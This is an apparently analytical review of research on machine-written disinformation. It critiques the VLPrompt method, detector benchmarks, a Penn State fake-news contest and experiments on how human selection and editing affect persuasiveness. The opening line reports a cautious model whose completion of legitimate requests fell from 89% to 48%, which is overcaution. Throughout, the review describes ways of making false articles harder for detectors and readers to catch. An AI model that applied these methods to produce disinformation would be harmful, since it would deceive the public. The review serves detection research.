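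A warning significantly reduced harmful actions in four of the five models. For Gemini-3.6-Flash, the most cautious of them, it cut harmful actions from 29% to 7% but also cut completion of legitimate requests from 89% to 48%.

### Are the false articles false?

Kanaan and colleagues had to write those notices separately because their first collection was unusable for that purpose. Four models had produced 10,794 texts in response to requests for misleading stories about recent events, and GPT-4o-mini had accepted 8,201 of them as credible and likely to spread. Two annotators examined 150 of the accepted texts and found 114 true, 28 unverifiable, 8 misleading and none verifiably false.

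The annotators often disagreed about whether a text was true or merely unverifiable, so the figure of 114 is uncertain. They agreed completely on which texts were problematic, and all eight of those contained a made-up statistic that had come from the instructions. Although the models had been asked for misinformation, much of the rest was about deception and resembled public service announcements. More than half of the accepted texts included at least two warnings about scams, for example in reports that hospitals were alerting patients to fake links.

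The selection step made this worse, because a filter that keeps the most credible-sounding texts will tend to keep true ones. For the same events, GPT-4o-mini accepted 90% of texts written as third-person reports but only 45% of those written as instructions to the reader.

For studies of detectors, true articles labelled false inflate the miss rate. Suppose a share *t* of the supposedly false articles is true, and the detector has a real miss rate *m* and a false-alarm rate *a*. The miss rate that researchers observe is then

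(1 − *t*)*m* + *t*(1 − *a*).

Consider a detector that misses 10% of false articles (*m*) and wrongly flags 10% of true ones (*a*). If a fifth of the articles labelled "false" are actually true, its observed miss rate is 26%. If 76% are true, as in the audit, the observed miss rate is about 71%, even if all the others are false. This good detector would then seem very poor, mostly because it had correctly labelled accurate articles as true.

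Question-answering experiments instead understate the harm of false passages, because some of the passages they test happen to be accurate and do no harm, which lowers the average. Becker and colleagues had two other models check whether each passage contradicted the correct answer and supported the intended wrong one. Only 26.9% of passages on factual questions and 37.3% on moral ones passed both checks. On the two tasks with only two possible answers, passages that passed the checks lowered accuracy three to seven times as much as the others.

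The audit covers one collection, and its result doesn't apply to every method. The models that wrote the collection's texts were given an event and a general request to mislead, but no particular falsehood to include. The altered-answer method is safer in this respect because each text has one specific statement to check. Pan and colleagues automated the check by requiring that the false answer match none of the reference answers. This would still accept a correct answer in different words, and it doesn't confirm that the finished document supports the false answer.

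MisBelief's subtle distortions stay so close to a real article that some may be defensible readings of it. The study's human evaluators rated how credible the evidence was, what it seemed intended to do and whether the warnings were useful, but these ratings don't establish that a claim is false. GPT-5 could have believed the subtler claims more in part because they were less wrong.

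## A comparison of automated methods without human-supplied falsehoods

Many pipelines start from a falsehood that a person supplied. Sun and colleagues ask whether a model can produce one from a true article alone. They make three criticisms of earlier methods. First, people have to collect or write false material for every article. Second, articles written from a short false summary lack supporting detail, because models are poor at making up concrete examples. Third, changing the answer to one question alters only the passages about that question, so the rest of the article may contradict them.

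The criticism about labour is only partly fair. In the original altered-answer study, GPT-3.5 generated the false answers, and the original summary-based study used false stories that were already in circulation. The sentence-replacing system of Huang and colleagues also generated its own falsehoods, and people only checked them. Some checking was necessary because 3.2% of the new sentences followed from the ones they replaced, and so were not false, even after training meant to prevent this.

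### How VLPrompt works

In VLPrompt, the model lists the main elements of a true article, such as its events, claims and opinions. It then changes several of them together to support one new conclusion, and writes an article of similar style and length. For example, to suggest that the Ashcombe library's reopening flopped, the model might reduce the turnout from 200 to 12 and say that the forty new seats never arrived. If it changed only the turnout, the article would still include the good news about the seats.

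The "VL" in VLPrompt stands for "variational-autoencoder-like". A variational autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress data into a short numerical code and rebuild the data from it. A conditional one also takes requirements, such as a style, as input. In VLPrompt, the list corresponds to the compressed article, so a detail is kept only if it gets onto the list. Theme and style are separate controls.

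It adds no mathematics, though. VLPrompt involves no training, no numerical code and no known distribution from which to draw new codes. Sun and colleagues write the probability of a false article X′ as

P(X′) = Σ P(X′ | Z, Cₜ, Cₛ) P(Z, Cₜ, Cₛ),

where Z is the list of elements, Cₜ the theme and Cₛ the style. This is the ordinary rule for adding up probabilities over intermediate steps. It would apply equally well to a person who takes notes on an article and rewrites it from them.

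The autoencoder analogy suggests rebuilding true articles from unaltered lists as a useful control. An autoencoder's builders test it in the same way, by rebuilding data from an unaltered code and measuring what gets lost. This control would have produced true machine-written articles, which the dataset lacks.

### Results on health news

That dataset, VLPFN, contains 1,360 true articles from the health sites NIH and WebMD, 469 human-written false articles from fact-checkers' archives, and 1,345 machine-written false ones. The machine-written articles come from eight setups, including VLPrompt, some variants of it, and versions of the two earlier methods. A model compared each new article with its source, and only those that differed in more than wording counted as usable. These are the main results:

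| | VLPrompt | Summary rewriting | Altered answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts that yielded a usable article | 64.7% | 58.0% | 12.6% |
| Model requests per usable article | 3.1 | 3.4 | 15.9 |
| False articles that readers spotted | 12.5% | 28.1% | 38.3% |
| Concrete detail (0 to 1) | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Consistent theme (0 to 1) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.84 |

The request counts include one request to write each article and one to check it, so the minimum is 2 per article. VLPrompt needed only slightly fewer requests than summary rewriting, and both needed far fewer than altered answers.

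The last two rows support the criticisms of earlier methods, since summary rewriting produced less detail than VLPrompt and altered answers produced less consistent articles. But summary rewriting was just as consistent as VLPrompt, and altered answers gave more detail. VLPrompt seems to be a reasonable compromise between the two, which is a more modest result than the abstract's claim that it "significantly outperforms the other prompt methods".

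### How much the reader scores can support

Two people judged ten articles from each setup and could give in-between marks, so each percentage is an average of 20 ratings. Out of 20 points, VLPrompt's score is equivalent to 2.5, summary rewriting's to 5.6 and altered answers' to 7.7. If the readers had spotted 3 of 20 articles in one group and 8 of 20 in another, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six. The actual evidence is weaker than that because both people rated the same articles.

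The reader scores may each average fewer than 20 ratings. Of the 48 scores in the paper, 41 are multiples of 1/32, to within rounding. Averaging 16 ratings given in half-point steps would produce such scores, but averaging 20 would not, so most scores are probably based on eight articles.

Detection rates also varied more among the variants of VLPrompt than among the main methods. Readers spotted 25.0% of the articles from one variant and 56.3% from another that differed only in leaving out the instruction to match style and length. Chance is at least as likely as style to explain this gap, because readers rated both variants as about equally neutral in tone.

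The readers also judged ten real articles, but the paper doesn't report how many of those they called false. A reader who trusted nearly everything would spot few false articles from any source.

Sun and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between VLPrompt and either earlier method (adjusted p-values of 0.99 and above). This doesn't establish that the methods are equally deceptive, because their test pools detector results with reader scores that measure different things. A high score indicates more successful deception on some of these measures but less on one.

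### The filter and the altered baselines

The success rates depend on what the filter counted as usable. Two evaluators looked at 80 articles it had rejected and agreed with 57 of the rejections. The other 23 differed from their sources, but in small ways that didn't change the theme. The filter therefore favours methods that change the theme, as VLPrompt and summary rewriting do, over a method that changes one answer.

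If the same share of rejected altered-answer articles (23 in 80) had counted as usable, that method's success rate would have been about 38% instead of 12.6%. This figure is rough because the 80 articles came from all eight setups. Altered answers would still rank last, but by a much smaller margin. Small changes can also be harmful, as with the lease dispute in the Ashcombe example.

A bigger limitation is that Sun and colleagues didn't test either baseline as published. To make the comparison fair, they removed the human-made falsehoods from both, so the model had to invent its own. That is a sensible way to compare three automated methods, but the study was meant to test whether better prompting can close the gap between machine-written disinformation with and without human help, and it included no method with human help. The readers also didn't see any of the 469 human-written false articles,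 so the study lacks even a loose comparison with people's own work.

### What the detector scores measure

Of the eight detectors tested on VLPFN, DualEmo, which uses the emotional content of a text, had the highest accuracy, at 0.842. A version of the language model Llama 2 that the team had trained further had the highest F1, at 0.859. These scores combine results for the human-written false articles and the output of all eight setups, so they don't show how well VLPrompt in particular evades detection.

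The F1 scores are also not all on the same footing. F1 is calculated for one class of articles, either the true or the false ones. If that class makes up a share *q* of the test articles, and a detector has precision *P* (how often it is right when it picks the class) and recall *R* (how much of the class it finds), then

accuracy = 1 − *q*(1 + *R*/*P* − 2*R*).

For Llama 2 this gives 0.836 = 1 − 0.285*q*, so *q* is about 0.57, which is the share of false articles in VLPFN. The value is nearly the same for five other detectors. For DualEmo and Grover, *q* is 0.43 and 0.45, close to the share of true articles, so the team seems to have scored those two on how well they recognised true news.

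All eight detectors were more accurate without the human-written false articles. Llama 2's accuracy rose from 0.836 to 0.971. But F1 fell for three detectors, and four of the six scored on false articles found a smaller share of them. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Llama 2's calculated false-alarm rate fell from about 21% to under 1%, while its calculated miss rate fell from 13% to 7%. The mix of articles in the test had also changed, and only about a third were now false.

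Sun and colleagues think that machine-written false articles resemble real news more than human-written ones do, so a detector trained on both kinds confuses the machine-written ones with real news. A simpler explanation is that, without the human-written false articles, machines wrote all the false articles and people wrote all the true ones. A detector could then succeed just by recognising machine writing, as the detectors in the summary-based study did.

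ChatGPT-3.5, which had no such training, missed 59% of the false articles in the full collection. *From Generation to Detection* (2025) found a similar weakness on a newer set of health articles. Without examples to guide them, GPT-4o and other models did much better on reliable articles than on unreliable ones.

Later detectors have passed 0.86. *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how predictable an article's words are to a model that has been told to write fake news. False articles tended to be more predictable, and a classifier trained on this difference reached an accuracy of 0.890 and an F1 of 0.926 on a 775-article version of VLPFN.

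That F1 looks too high. With 375 false and 400 true articles, an accuracy of 0.890 limits F1 to about 0.90 unless the test portion had a very uneven mix of the two, and an appendix gives 0.900 for what appears to be the same test. The paper's scores for two older detectors match those of Sun and colleagues to three decimal places, so they presumably come from the larger collection. The new detector is probably better, but it is unclear by how much.

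### Traces of the rewriting

The reviewers who compared VLPFN's false articles with their sources noticed that models often reversed the conclusion and left the surrounding details unchanged. In one case, a model changed a report that drinking more water may lower the risk of heart failure to say that it may raise the risk. Sun and colleagues suggest that readers look out for negative words, but these are a weak clue because accurate health warnings also contain many of them.

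The researchers also had ChatGPT-3.5 explain how each false article differed from its source, and counted how often words appeared in its explanations. The most common differences were omitted details and new concerns. Spotting an omission requires comparing the article with its source, so this finding helps a fact-checker who can find the source much more than an ordinary reader.

Other traces are visible in the article itself. For *Fact Manipulation in News*, Golob and Sittar (2024) took 426 reports on the Syrian war, all labelled true by annotators, and sorted their facts into seven categories, such as the place, the date and who was responsible. In each of 100 articles, a model replaced three of the seven facts, one at a time. More than 90% of the new facts appeared in the text, but the old ones often remained elsewhere, especially in long reports. When the model moved an event to another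 town, it usually kept the old neighbourhood. Some changes introduced no falsehood, such as describing casualties as civilians when the original report had implied this without stating it.

Golob and Sittar conclude that a sceptical reader who compared the background with the event would not trust these articles. They read only ten articles closely and used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. VLPrompt changes elements together to avoid this problem, but the two studies differ in model and subject, so we can't tell from them how much that step helps.

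Sittar, Golob and Smiljanić (2025) found the same problem in a follow-up on vaccination news, *Synthetic News Generation for Fake News Classification*. The model tended to shorten long articles and sometimes left old claims beside new ones. One article kept a warning that marijuana can harm memory and learning, added a claim that marijuana helps young people solve problems, and ended with the "Pants on Fire" verdict that a fact-checker had given to a different claim in the original.

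Such traces make these articles poor training material. Adding them to the training data lowered the F1 of conventional detectors on ordinary fake news by 7.1% on average. BERT, a language model often used for classification, gained about one point when the articles made up a tenth of its training data, but its score fell when they made up a larger share.

### Stronger models and the remaining human work

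Automated changes become harder for programs to detect with a stronger model and more revision. *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback* (Chen, Huang and Dhingra, 2024) used GPT-4o to put errors into NBC News stories and revise them over several rounds. A detector's score was how often it rated a random true story as more plausible than a random false one. A GPT-4o detector that could consult other news reports scored 82.4% on the first versions and 64.9% on the last. It still scored 86.1% on the last versions when given Google results instead, and people with access to Google labelled 99% of a sample correctly.

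Ma, Liu and colleagues (*RADAR*, 2026) trained small detectors on similar changes. With retrieved news as evidence, the detectors scored 74% to 76% on the same measure, and 69% to 70% on false articles by GPT-5.3 Instant, whose output was not in their training data. The study did not include human readers, so it does not show whether the articles that escaped detection would have convinced anyone.

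MegaFake, by Wang and colleagues, describes VLPrompt in its review of earlier methods as aiming for consistency "without human intervention". That is accurate for the falsehood itself, but Chen and colleagues still had to check all 431 of their final pairs by hand. They discarded 29, mostly because the rewritten story didn't contradict the original. A propagandist could skip that check and post the failures along with the rest. But a propagandist who automates the process can't choose the falsehood, which matters a great deal to someone with a particular lie to spread, though little to someone who wants false articles in bulk.

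## What people add: evidence from a fake-news writing contest

Researchers can rarely tell from a finished article what a person contributed to it. A contest at Penn State University in April 2024 provided this information, because its entrants used chat models to write false news stories and then described their process. *Have LLMs Reopened the Pandora's Box of AI-Generated Fake News?* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 252 stories that 110 entrants submitted and compared how well 84 other people and three language models could detect them.

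The entrants' accounts are valuable because propagandists do not usually explain their methods, but the accounts are incomplete. Wang and colleagues worked from free-form descriptions, not records of the conversations with the models, so an entrant who fixed two sentences and forgot to mention it would count as not having edited. Wang and colleagues later built MANYFAKE on the contest's categories, and in presenting it they concede that people with a political aim may work differently from students and staff competing for a prize.

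Penn State announced prizes of $500, $300 and $200 for the stories that fooled the most readers, but according to the paper, a panel of experts chose the winners for persuasiveness and impact. Under either rule, entrants were writing for people, and evading a detector did not count toward a prize.

### How the entrants worked

Wang and colleagues sorted the accounts into four ways of starting a story and seven later steps. The table shows the four ways of starting and the two later steps in which a person could change the finished text. Its last five columns cover only stories without pictures. The paper gives percentages, and the counts in the table are the only whole numbers that fit them.

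| What the entrant did | Share of all stories | Text-only stories | Caught by readers | GPT-4o | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly for a story | 26.6% | 59 | 40 | 37 | 44 | 27 |
| Gave a false statement to expand | 46.0% | 70 | 46 | 48 | 51 | 28 |
| Gave true facts to distort | 11.5% | 17 | 12 | 8 | 11 | 5 |
| Gave an existing article to imitate | 17.1% | 40 | 24 | 20 | 23 | 12 |
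| Revised the text by hand | 9.1% | 13 | 5 | 10 | 11 | 3 |
| Added true facts afterwards | 2.0% | 2 or 4 | half | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Entrants most often contributed the falsehood itself. After that, they mostly left the writing to the model. They asked for a particular style in 24.2% of the stories and repeatedly asked for improvements in 22.2%, while 20.2% involved invented quotations or citations. Entrants chose among several drafts for 4.4% of the stories. Fewer than one story in ten involved any reported editing by hand, so "human–AI collaboration" in this contest seldom meant a person rewrote the article.

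Asking directly for a story comes closest to plain prompting. But entrants who started that way could still revise the result, so the contest has no group limited to plain prompting.

### What readers and models caught

Each of the 84 readers judged nine false stories and nine real ones without using the internet. Three readers judged each false story. Nearly all the readers were students, and 62 of them used generative AI at least once a week, so they were not a cross-section of the public.

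Readers caught about 60% of the false stories, and so did GPT-4o. Gemini 1.5 Flash caught 69% and a small Llama 3.1 model caught 39%. All three models date from 2024 and are far behind current ones.

Readers and GPT-4o were about equally good at spotting false stories, but GPT-4o was much better at recognising real ones. Wang and colleagues report that models were 68% better than people at this, which is a relative difference, not a gap in percentage points. Working back from their analysis of variance gives rates of about 53% for readers and 89% for GPT-4o. Readers called 60% of the false stories false, but they also called 47% of the real ones false, which is not much better than guessing. GPT-4o also missed about 40% of the false stories, but it called only about 11% of the real ones false.

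Some of GPT-4o's advantage may come from memory. The real stories came from outlets such as CNN and *The New York Times*, and Wang and colleagues suggest that training on online news helped GPT-4o recognise them. They tested Gemini and Llama only on false stories, so those models' false-alarm rates are unknown.

Readers also overlooked a clue the organisers had left by accident. All 35 real stories came with a picture, but only 63 of the 252 false ones did, so every story without a picture was false. By the majority verdict of each story's three readers, people caught exactly two thirds of the false stories with pictures and two thirds of those without.

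### The effect of the warning

Wang and colleagues think readers distrusted so many real stories because they knew that some of the stories were fake. The contest can't confirm this because it had no comparison group of unwarned readers. The organisers had also picked unusual real stories so that readers would not already know them, and such stories are easy to mistake for fakes.

But other research makes the explanation plausible. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, ran experiments with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation mostly lowered belief in false claims, but they also lowered belief in true ones. The effects were largely insignificant in Hong Kong and had disappeared a week later in the United States. A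 review, *How can we combat online misinformation?* (2022), reports that general warnings also reduced belief in both true and false headlines, but it rates the evidence that such warnings work as weak.

People tend to assume that what they read is true unless they are warned. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* cites experiments in which people made suspicious became better at spotting false messages and worse at recognising true ones. Ordinary readers would therefore probably catch fewer than 60% of stories like these, unless they looked something up.

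### Stories revised by hand

In the paper's most surprising result, readers caught 38.5% of the stories that entrants had revised by hand, while GPT-4o caught 76.9% and Gemini 84.6%. The revisions typically removed unnatural phrases, fake names or unlikely places. Entrants revised 23 stories by hand, or 9.1% of the entries, but these detection rates seem to be based on only 13 stories, because 13 is the only number up to 23 that fits all three percentages.

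Thirteen stories leave a lot of room for chance. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval, a range of true rates reasonably compatible with a result. If a detector catches a share *p* of *n* stories, the 95% interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

| | Hand-revised stories caught | 95% interval | Rate on all text-only stories |
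|---|---|---|---|
| Readers (majority of three) | 5 of 13 | 18% to 64% | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 10 of 13 | 50% to 92% | 59% |
| Gemini | 11 of 13 | 58% to 96% | 68% |
| Llama | 3 of 13 | 8% to 50% | about 39% |

The evidence that hand revision fooled people is suggestive. If these 13 stories had been as easy to catch as the rest, readers would have caught five or fewer about 3% of the time. But the paper compares eleven methods, so chance could produce at least one result this low about a quarter of the time.

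Majority voting also makes the drop look larger. When most people get a story wrong, a vote among three of them is wrong more often than one person is. If the three judged independently, a drop in the majority score from 67% to 38.5% would mean that the share caught by a single reader fell from about 60% to 42%.

There is less evidence that revision made the stories easier for models. GPT-4o and Gemini both did better on these 13 stories than on the rest, but each would have done at least this well by chance about 15% of the time, and Llama did worse on these stories than on the rest.

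Readers and models judged the same 13 stories, so the strength of the evidence for a difference between them depends on how many of the same stories they caught, which the paper doesn't show. Depending on that overlap, a gap as large as the one between readers and GPT-4o would arise by chance 6% to 23% of the time. For Gemini, the range is 3% to 11%.

Hand editing may therefore deceive people while making a story easier for some models to catch. This conclusion is tentative, but the result is evidence against the view that editing defeats every filter. GPT-4o would catch half of the hand-revised stories even at the bottom of its interval, and its low false-alarm rate on real news shows that it wasn't labeling everything false. However, entrants weren't trying to fool a model, so the contest can't show how well deliberate attempts would work.

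### Why editing might affect people and models differently

Wang and colleagues say their result agrees with *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* (Chen and Shu, 2023), which found that models detect human-written misinformation more easily than the machine-written kind. GPT-4 caught 48.6% of human-written false political news stories, but only 34.8% after ChatGPT had rewritten them to be more convincing. If revising a story by hand makes it more like human writing, it might well also make it easier for a model to detect.

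But people in that study showed the same pattern. Ten crowdworkers caught an average of 40.7% of the human-written false stories and 24.2% of the rewritten ones. If the explanation were complete, revision by hand should have helped the contest's readers too, but they did worse, so it fits only half of the result.

The kind of revision may matter more. If an entrant replaces a made-up town with a real one, a reader who can't look anything up may find the familiar name reassuring, but a model might have enough information about the town to detect that something is wrong. This is a guess that the contest did not test.

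People and programs also respond differently when the task is to recognise machine writing. *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026) cites earlier work by Ippolito and colleagues, who found that automatic detection is easiest when humans are fooled. The parallel is loose because their finding concerns authorship, not truth.

### Stories built on real material

A larger group of stories gives better evidence on whether real material helps a falsehood get past a model. Entrants had supplied true facts or an existing article for 57 of the text-only stories in the table. GPT-4o caught 49% of these, compared with 66% of the 129 stories that began with a direct request or a false statement. Gemini caught 60% of the first group and 74% of the second, and Llama caught 30% and 43%. Readers did about equally well on both groups, at 63% and 67%.

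The groups were combined in this way after the results were known, and a few stories may count twice because their writers used more than one starting method. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as GPT-4o's about 3% of the time. Still, all three models did worse on stories built from real material, and each group is several times larger than the set of hand-revised stories. The results give modest support to the claim that pipelines are harder for models to filter, but little support to the idea that they are harder for people.

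The result for true facts added afterwards is in the same direction but provides almost no evidence on its own. Entrants reported this step for only five stories. Because readers scored exactly 50%, either two or four of the five were text-only, and the three models detected none of those. Even if there were four, the 95% interval for each model's detection rate runs from 0% to 49%.

### A comparison with stories that involved little human work

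In an appendix, Wang and colleagues conclude that human involvement makes false stories much harder for models to detect. They compared the contest entries with 300 ChatGPT-3.5 stories from Chen and Shu's collection, which involved very little human input. GPT-4o caught 77% of the ChatGPT stories and 65% of the contest's political ones. The rates were 80% and 59% for Gemini, and 73% and 47% for Llama. The paper reports an average drop of 26%, or about 20 percentage points.

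The two sets differ in more than the amount of human work, and only 34 of the contest's stories are political. The paper describes all 300 comparison stories as political, but at least a third were probably about health. According to Chen and Shu, one of the two methods used produced 100 news items in which the model invented details without being asked to mislead. The other produced 100 false health stories and 100 political rumours. Together these add up to 300, the size of the comparison set.

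Even the contest stories that began with a direct request were harder to catch than the comparison set. GPT-4o caught 63% of them, Gemini 75% and Llama 46%. Some of their authors may have added human steps later, but part of the gap probably comes from the subjects or the models that wrote the stories. The average drop of 26% therefore does not measure what people add.

### Why the choice of method matters

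Entrants chose their own subjects and methods, so an apparent difference between methods may come from the subjects instead. Subject can greatly affect detection. GPT-4o caught only 7 of the 24 text-only stories about local events, while the majority of readers caught 16. The readers lived or worked in the area, and the model had probably learned little about it. If few of the hand-revised stories were local, that alone could have raised GPT-4o's score on them.

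Skill could have a similar effect, because someone who takes the trouble to revise a story may also have picked a more plausible falsehood, and readers might have believed the unedited draft just as readily. According to the Penn State Center for Socially Responsible AI's *Fake-a-thon* page, entrants could submit as many stories as they liked, so the 13 hand-revised stories may be the work of only a few people. If so, the intervals are too narrow, because they assume the stories are independent.

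A better test would have people edit a random half of a set of drafts, then show both halves to the same readers and models. MANYFAKE can't serve as this test because its clean-up was automatic. Experiments on persuasion come closer, but they measure whether a text changes people's minds, not whether readers can tell that it is false.

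## Experiments on whether human editing makes machine-written text more persuasive

A reader may take an article for real news, find it credible, or change an opinion because of it, and any of these can happen without the others. The Penn State contest measured only whether readers took stories for real news. They caught few of the hand-revised stories, but this doesn't show that revision changed anybody's mind.

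"Real" can also mean written by a person, which is different from being trusted. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (2026), readers recognised 48.9% of the posts altered by Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only 37.2% of those altered by Gemma 3, a much smaller model. Yet they rated the Gemma posts as less trustworthy.

A text can persuade readers even when they believe an AI wrote it. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, machine-written policy messages moved readers' views by an average of 9.74 points on a 0–100 scale. Readers told that the author was an AI moved about one point less than those told it was a person, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Nearly 95% of those told it was an AI believed the label. Editing that only hides machine authorship therefore probably makes a text little more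 persuasive, though it may help the text get past a machine-text detector.

*Trust in Disinformation Narratives* (2025) found that people trusted machine-written and human-written fake news about equally, but this doesn't show whether either kind changed their views.

### Early experiments with selected drafts

In the first experiments, people chose among a model's drafts but did not rewrite them. In *Truth, Lies, and Automation* (2021), Ben Buchanan and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) tried GPT-3, a 2020 model, on six tasks common in disinformation campaigns. They called this a human-machine team because a person writes the instructions and picks from the output. In one test, survey respondents read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and people had selected, and the share who opposed sanctions on China doubled.

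CSET's summary gives this result only as a ratio, and a doubling from 10% to 20% would be a much smaller change than one from 30% to 60%. The result also can't show how much selection helped, because people had selected all five messages.

The same problem affects the news experiment in *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020). The researchers had three sizes of GPT-2 continue a *New York Times* report about a North Korean cargo ship that the United States had seized. They discarded drafts that contained language mistakes or factual errors or strayed off topic, and kept the most convincing. About 500 people took part for each model size, 1,512 in all. Readers mostly could not tell the machine-written stories from human writing, but reading them did little to change views on foreign policy. That is not very surprising, since GPT-2 was continuing a news report,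 not arguing for a policy.

The selection of stories may also have been less strict than it sounds. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* gives as examples of errors that led to rejection a congressman who chairs a nonexistent committee and a claim that "DPRK" stands for the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Both errors appear in the stories that the appendix lists as shown to respondents.

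### What selection added to GPT-3 propaganda

Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) made a comparison with unselected drafts in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*. They took six short articles from covert propaganda campaigns that investigators had linked to Iran or Russia, and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. In December 2021, they surveyed 8,221 US adults. Each respondent judged the main claims of four of the original articles without reading anything about them, then judged the main claims of the other two after reading an article on each of those topics.

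| What respondents had read | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing on the topic | 24.4% |
| Original propaganda | 47.4% |
| GPT-3 articles, all drafts | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, minus two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles from human-edited input | 46.4% |
| The best of three drafts from human-edited input | 52.7% |

These are changes of opinion, and they didn't depend on much trust. Only 38.7% of respondents found the original propaganda trustworthy.

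Removing the two drafts that never made the intended claim raised agreement by 2.1 points, and the remaining gap between GPT-3 and the original propaganda was no longer statistically significant. To lower the average that much, two drafts out of 18 must have scored about 19 points below the others on their topics (2.1 × 18 ÷ 2), roughly the whole effect of reading a GPT-3 article (19.1 points). The person who removed them was discarding articles that had almost no effect on readers, which is much easier than telling a good article from a slightly better one.

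If a share *f* of drafts fail, and failed drafts persuade *d* points less than the others, removing them raises the average by *f* × *d*. If a newer model missed the point in only 1 of 100 drafts, removing the failures would raise the average by only about 0.2 points, assuming the same *d*. Drafts of deliberate falsehoods may fail more often. In a sample of MANYFAKE drafts, 6.5% were refusals or gave the falsehood away, and removing them would raise the average by about 1.2 points.

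The 46.4% figure comes from editing GPT-3's input rather than its output. Goldstein and colleagues improved the English in the example articles and replaced an excerpt from the original propaganda with their own statement of its claim. Respondents then judged that same statement, so part of the 2.9-point gain may come from articles that matched the survey question more closely. The researchers recognised that their design might favour GPT-3 and also compared credibility and writing style, on which GPT-3's articles did at least as well as the original propaganda.

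The 52.7% figure covers only the best draft on each topic, meaning the one that persuaded the most respondents. Nobody could have known which draft that was before the survey, so a propagandist would need some way to find the better ones. Choosing drafts by their results also raises the figure, because some drafts do well by luck. If the respondents were divided evenly, each article had at most about 390 readers, and the best of three equally persuasive drafts would score about two points above their average by chance. The actual lead was 6.3 points, so most of it probably reflects real differences between drafts.

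### How well people pick the best draft

Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, tested how much more persuasive a model's messages are when ordinary people select them. In late 2022 they collected messages from GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 in favour of a smoking ban and an assault weapons ban. People who already leaned towards the policy each read five messages and picked the one they thought would be most persuasive. Other participants, 1,203 for smoking and 2,016 for weapons, then read a picked message, a random one from the same model, one written by a layperson, or a text on an unrelated subject.

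| Gain in support over the unrelated text (0–100 scale) | Smoking ban | Weapons ban |
|---|---|---|
| Random machine message | 3.62 | 1.81 |
| Machine message picked by a person | 5.04 | 2.35 |
| Message written by a layperson | 3.36 | 2.35 |

Across both studies, picking messages added 0.94 points, with a 95% interval from −0.01 to 1.88, so the true gain could be zero or could be large relative to effects this small. This is the cleanest test of selection alone, because the picked and random messages came from the same pool and nobody changed their wording. The propaganda study used a different scale, so we can't compare its 6.3 directly with 0.94. Still, people choosing by judgement seem to get only part of the gain that selection could offer.

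It is not clear that models judge persuasiveness better than people do. *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026) had models rewrite partisan news to make readers on the other side more receptive to it, and found that the models consistently overestimated how well their rewrites would work. It concludes that people must still evaluate the drafts. This is sensible, but people may misjudge them too, since Bai and colleagues cite research in which laypeople forecast persuasion poorly.

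Operators who test drafts on an audience don't have to predict which ones will work. In Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021), Buchanan describes GPT-3 as a way for operators to test many versions of a message and find out which ones work. The 52.7% figure is a better guide to the results of choosing drafts this way than to the results of relying on an editor's judgment.

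### Changing the words

There is less evidence about rewriting, and much of it concerns outcomes other than persuasion. In *More Human than Human*, Zhao, Song and colleagues (2023) expected stories that interleaved human and machine-written text to do better than stories by a model alone, but readers preferred the model's stories. The paper's two tests had roughly 500 participants each, who gave an overall score or preference and rated qualities such as logic and plausibility.

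This is a good reason not to assume that a human contribution always improves a text. But a person who writes alternate passages can easily break the thread of a story, while an editor works on the finished text and can repair it. The participants also judged stories, and a story that people like less may still change their minds.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 UK adults for their views on political proposals. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o wrote paragraphs from their answers, and participants could edit each paragraph until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23% of the paragraphs, and most of those edits were light. In a follow-up, warning participants that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme didn't make them edit more often.

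In June 2026, 7,996 other people reported their opinions before and after reading some of these paragraphs. The AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 0–100 scale than paragraphs the same writers had composed themselves. The test did not compare edited paragraphs with their unedited versions, but editing is unlikely to explain the advantage. If writers had edited 23% of the AI-assisted paragraphs, each edited one would have had to move opinions about six more points to produce the whole difference.

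Röttger and colleagues also compared cases where the model had greatly changed how the writer came across, for instance as more confident or better informed, with cases where it had changed little. The advantage was 2.87 points in the first group and not significant in the second. An editor who restores the writer's own voice might therefore also remove what made the text persuasive. But the models changed impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so some of the 2.87 points may just reflect that weakness.

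Their main study comes closer to isolating the effect of the edits, because its readers rated both versions of the paragraphs that writers had changed. Leaving out the edits did not materially change the findings about how readers saw the writers. This is to be expected because the edits were so rare and light, and it is weak evidence about what a determined editor could do.

The kind of change probably matters more than the amount. In *Can AI Debias the News?*, a model's rewrites made readers more receptive only when they addressed an article's ideological framing; softening the language was not enough. If the same is true of human editing, the light polishing that most people do is the kind least likely to change an opinion.

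### When the unedited text is already strong

Human help was easier to justify with GPT-3, whose articles sometimes strayed from their point. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* tested GPT-4 on 4,955 people and found that its messages on polarised US issues rivalled those of human persuasion experts, and did better on some issues. Having the model adopt the language and beliefs of a political party made no significant difference overall, whereas better human input had seemed to help GPT-3.

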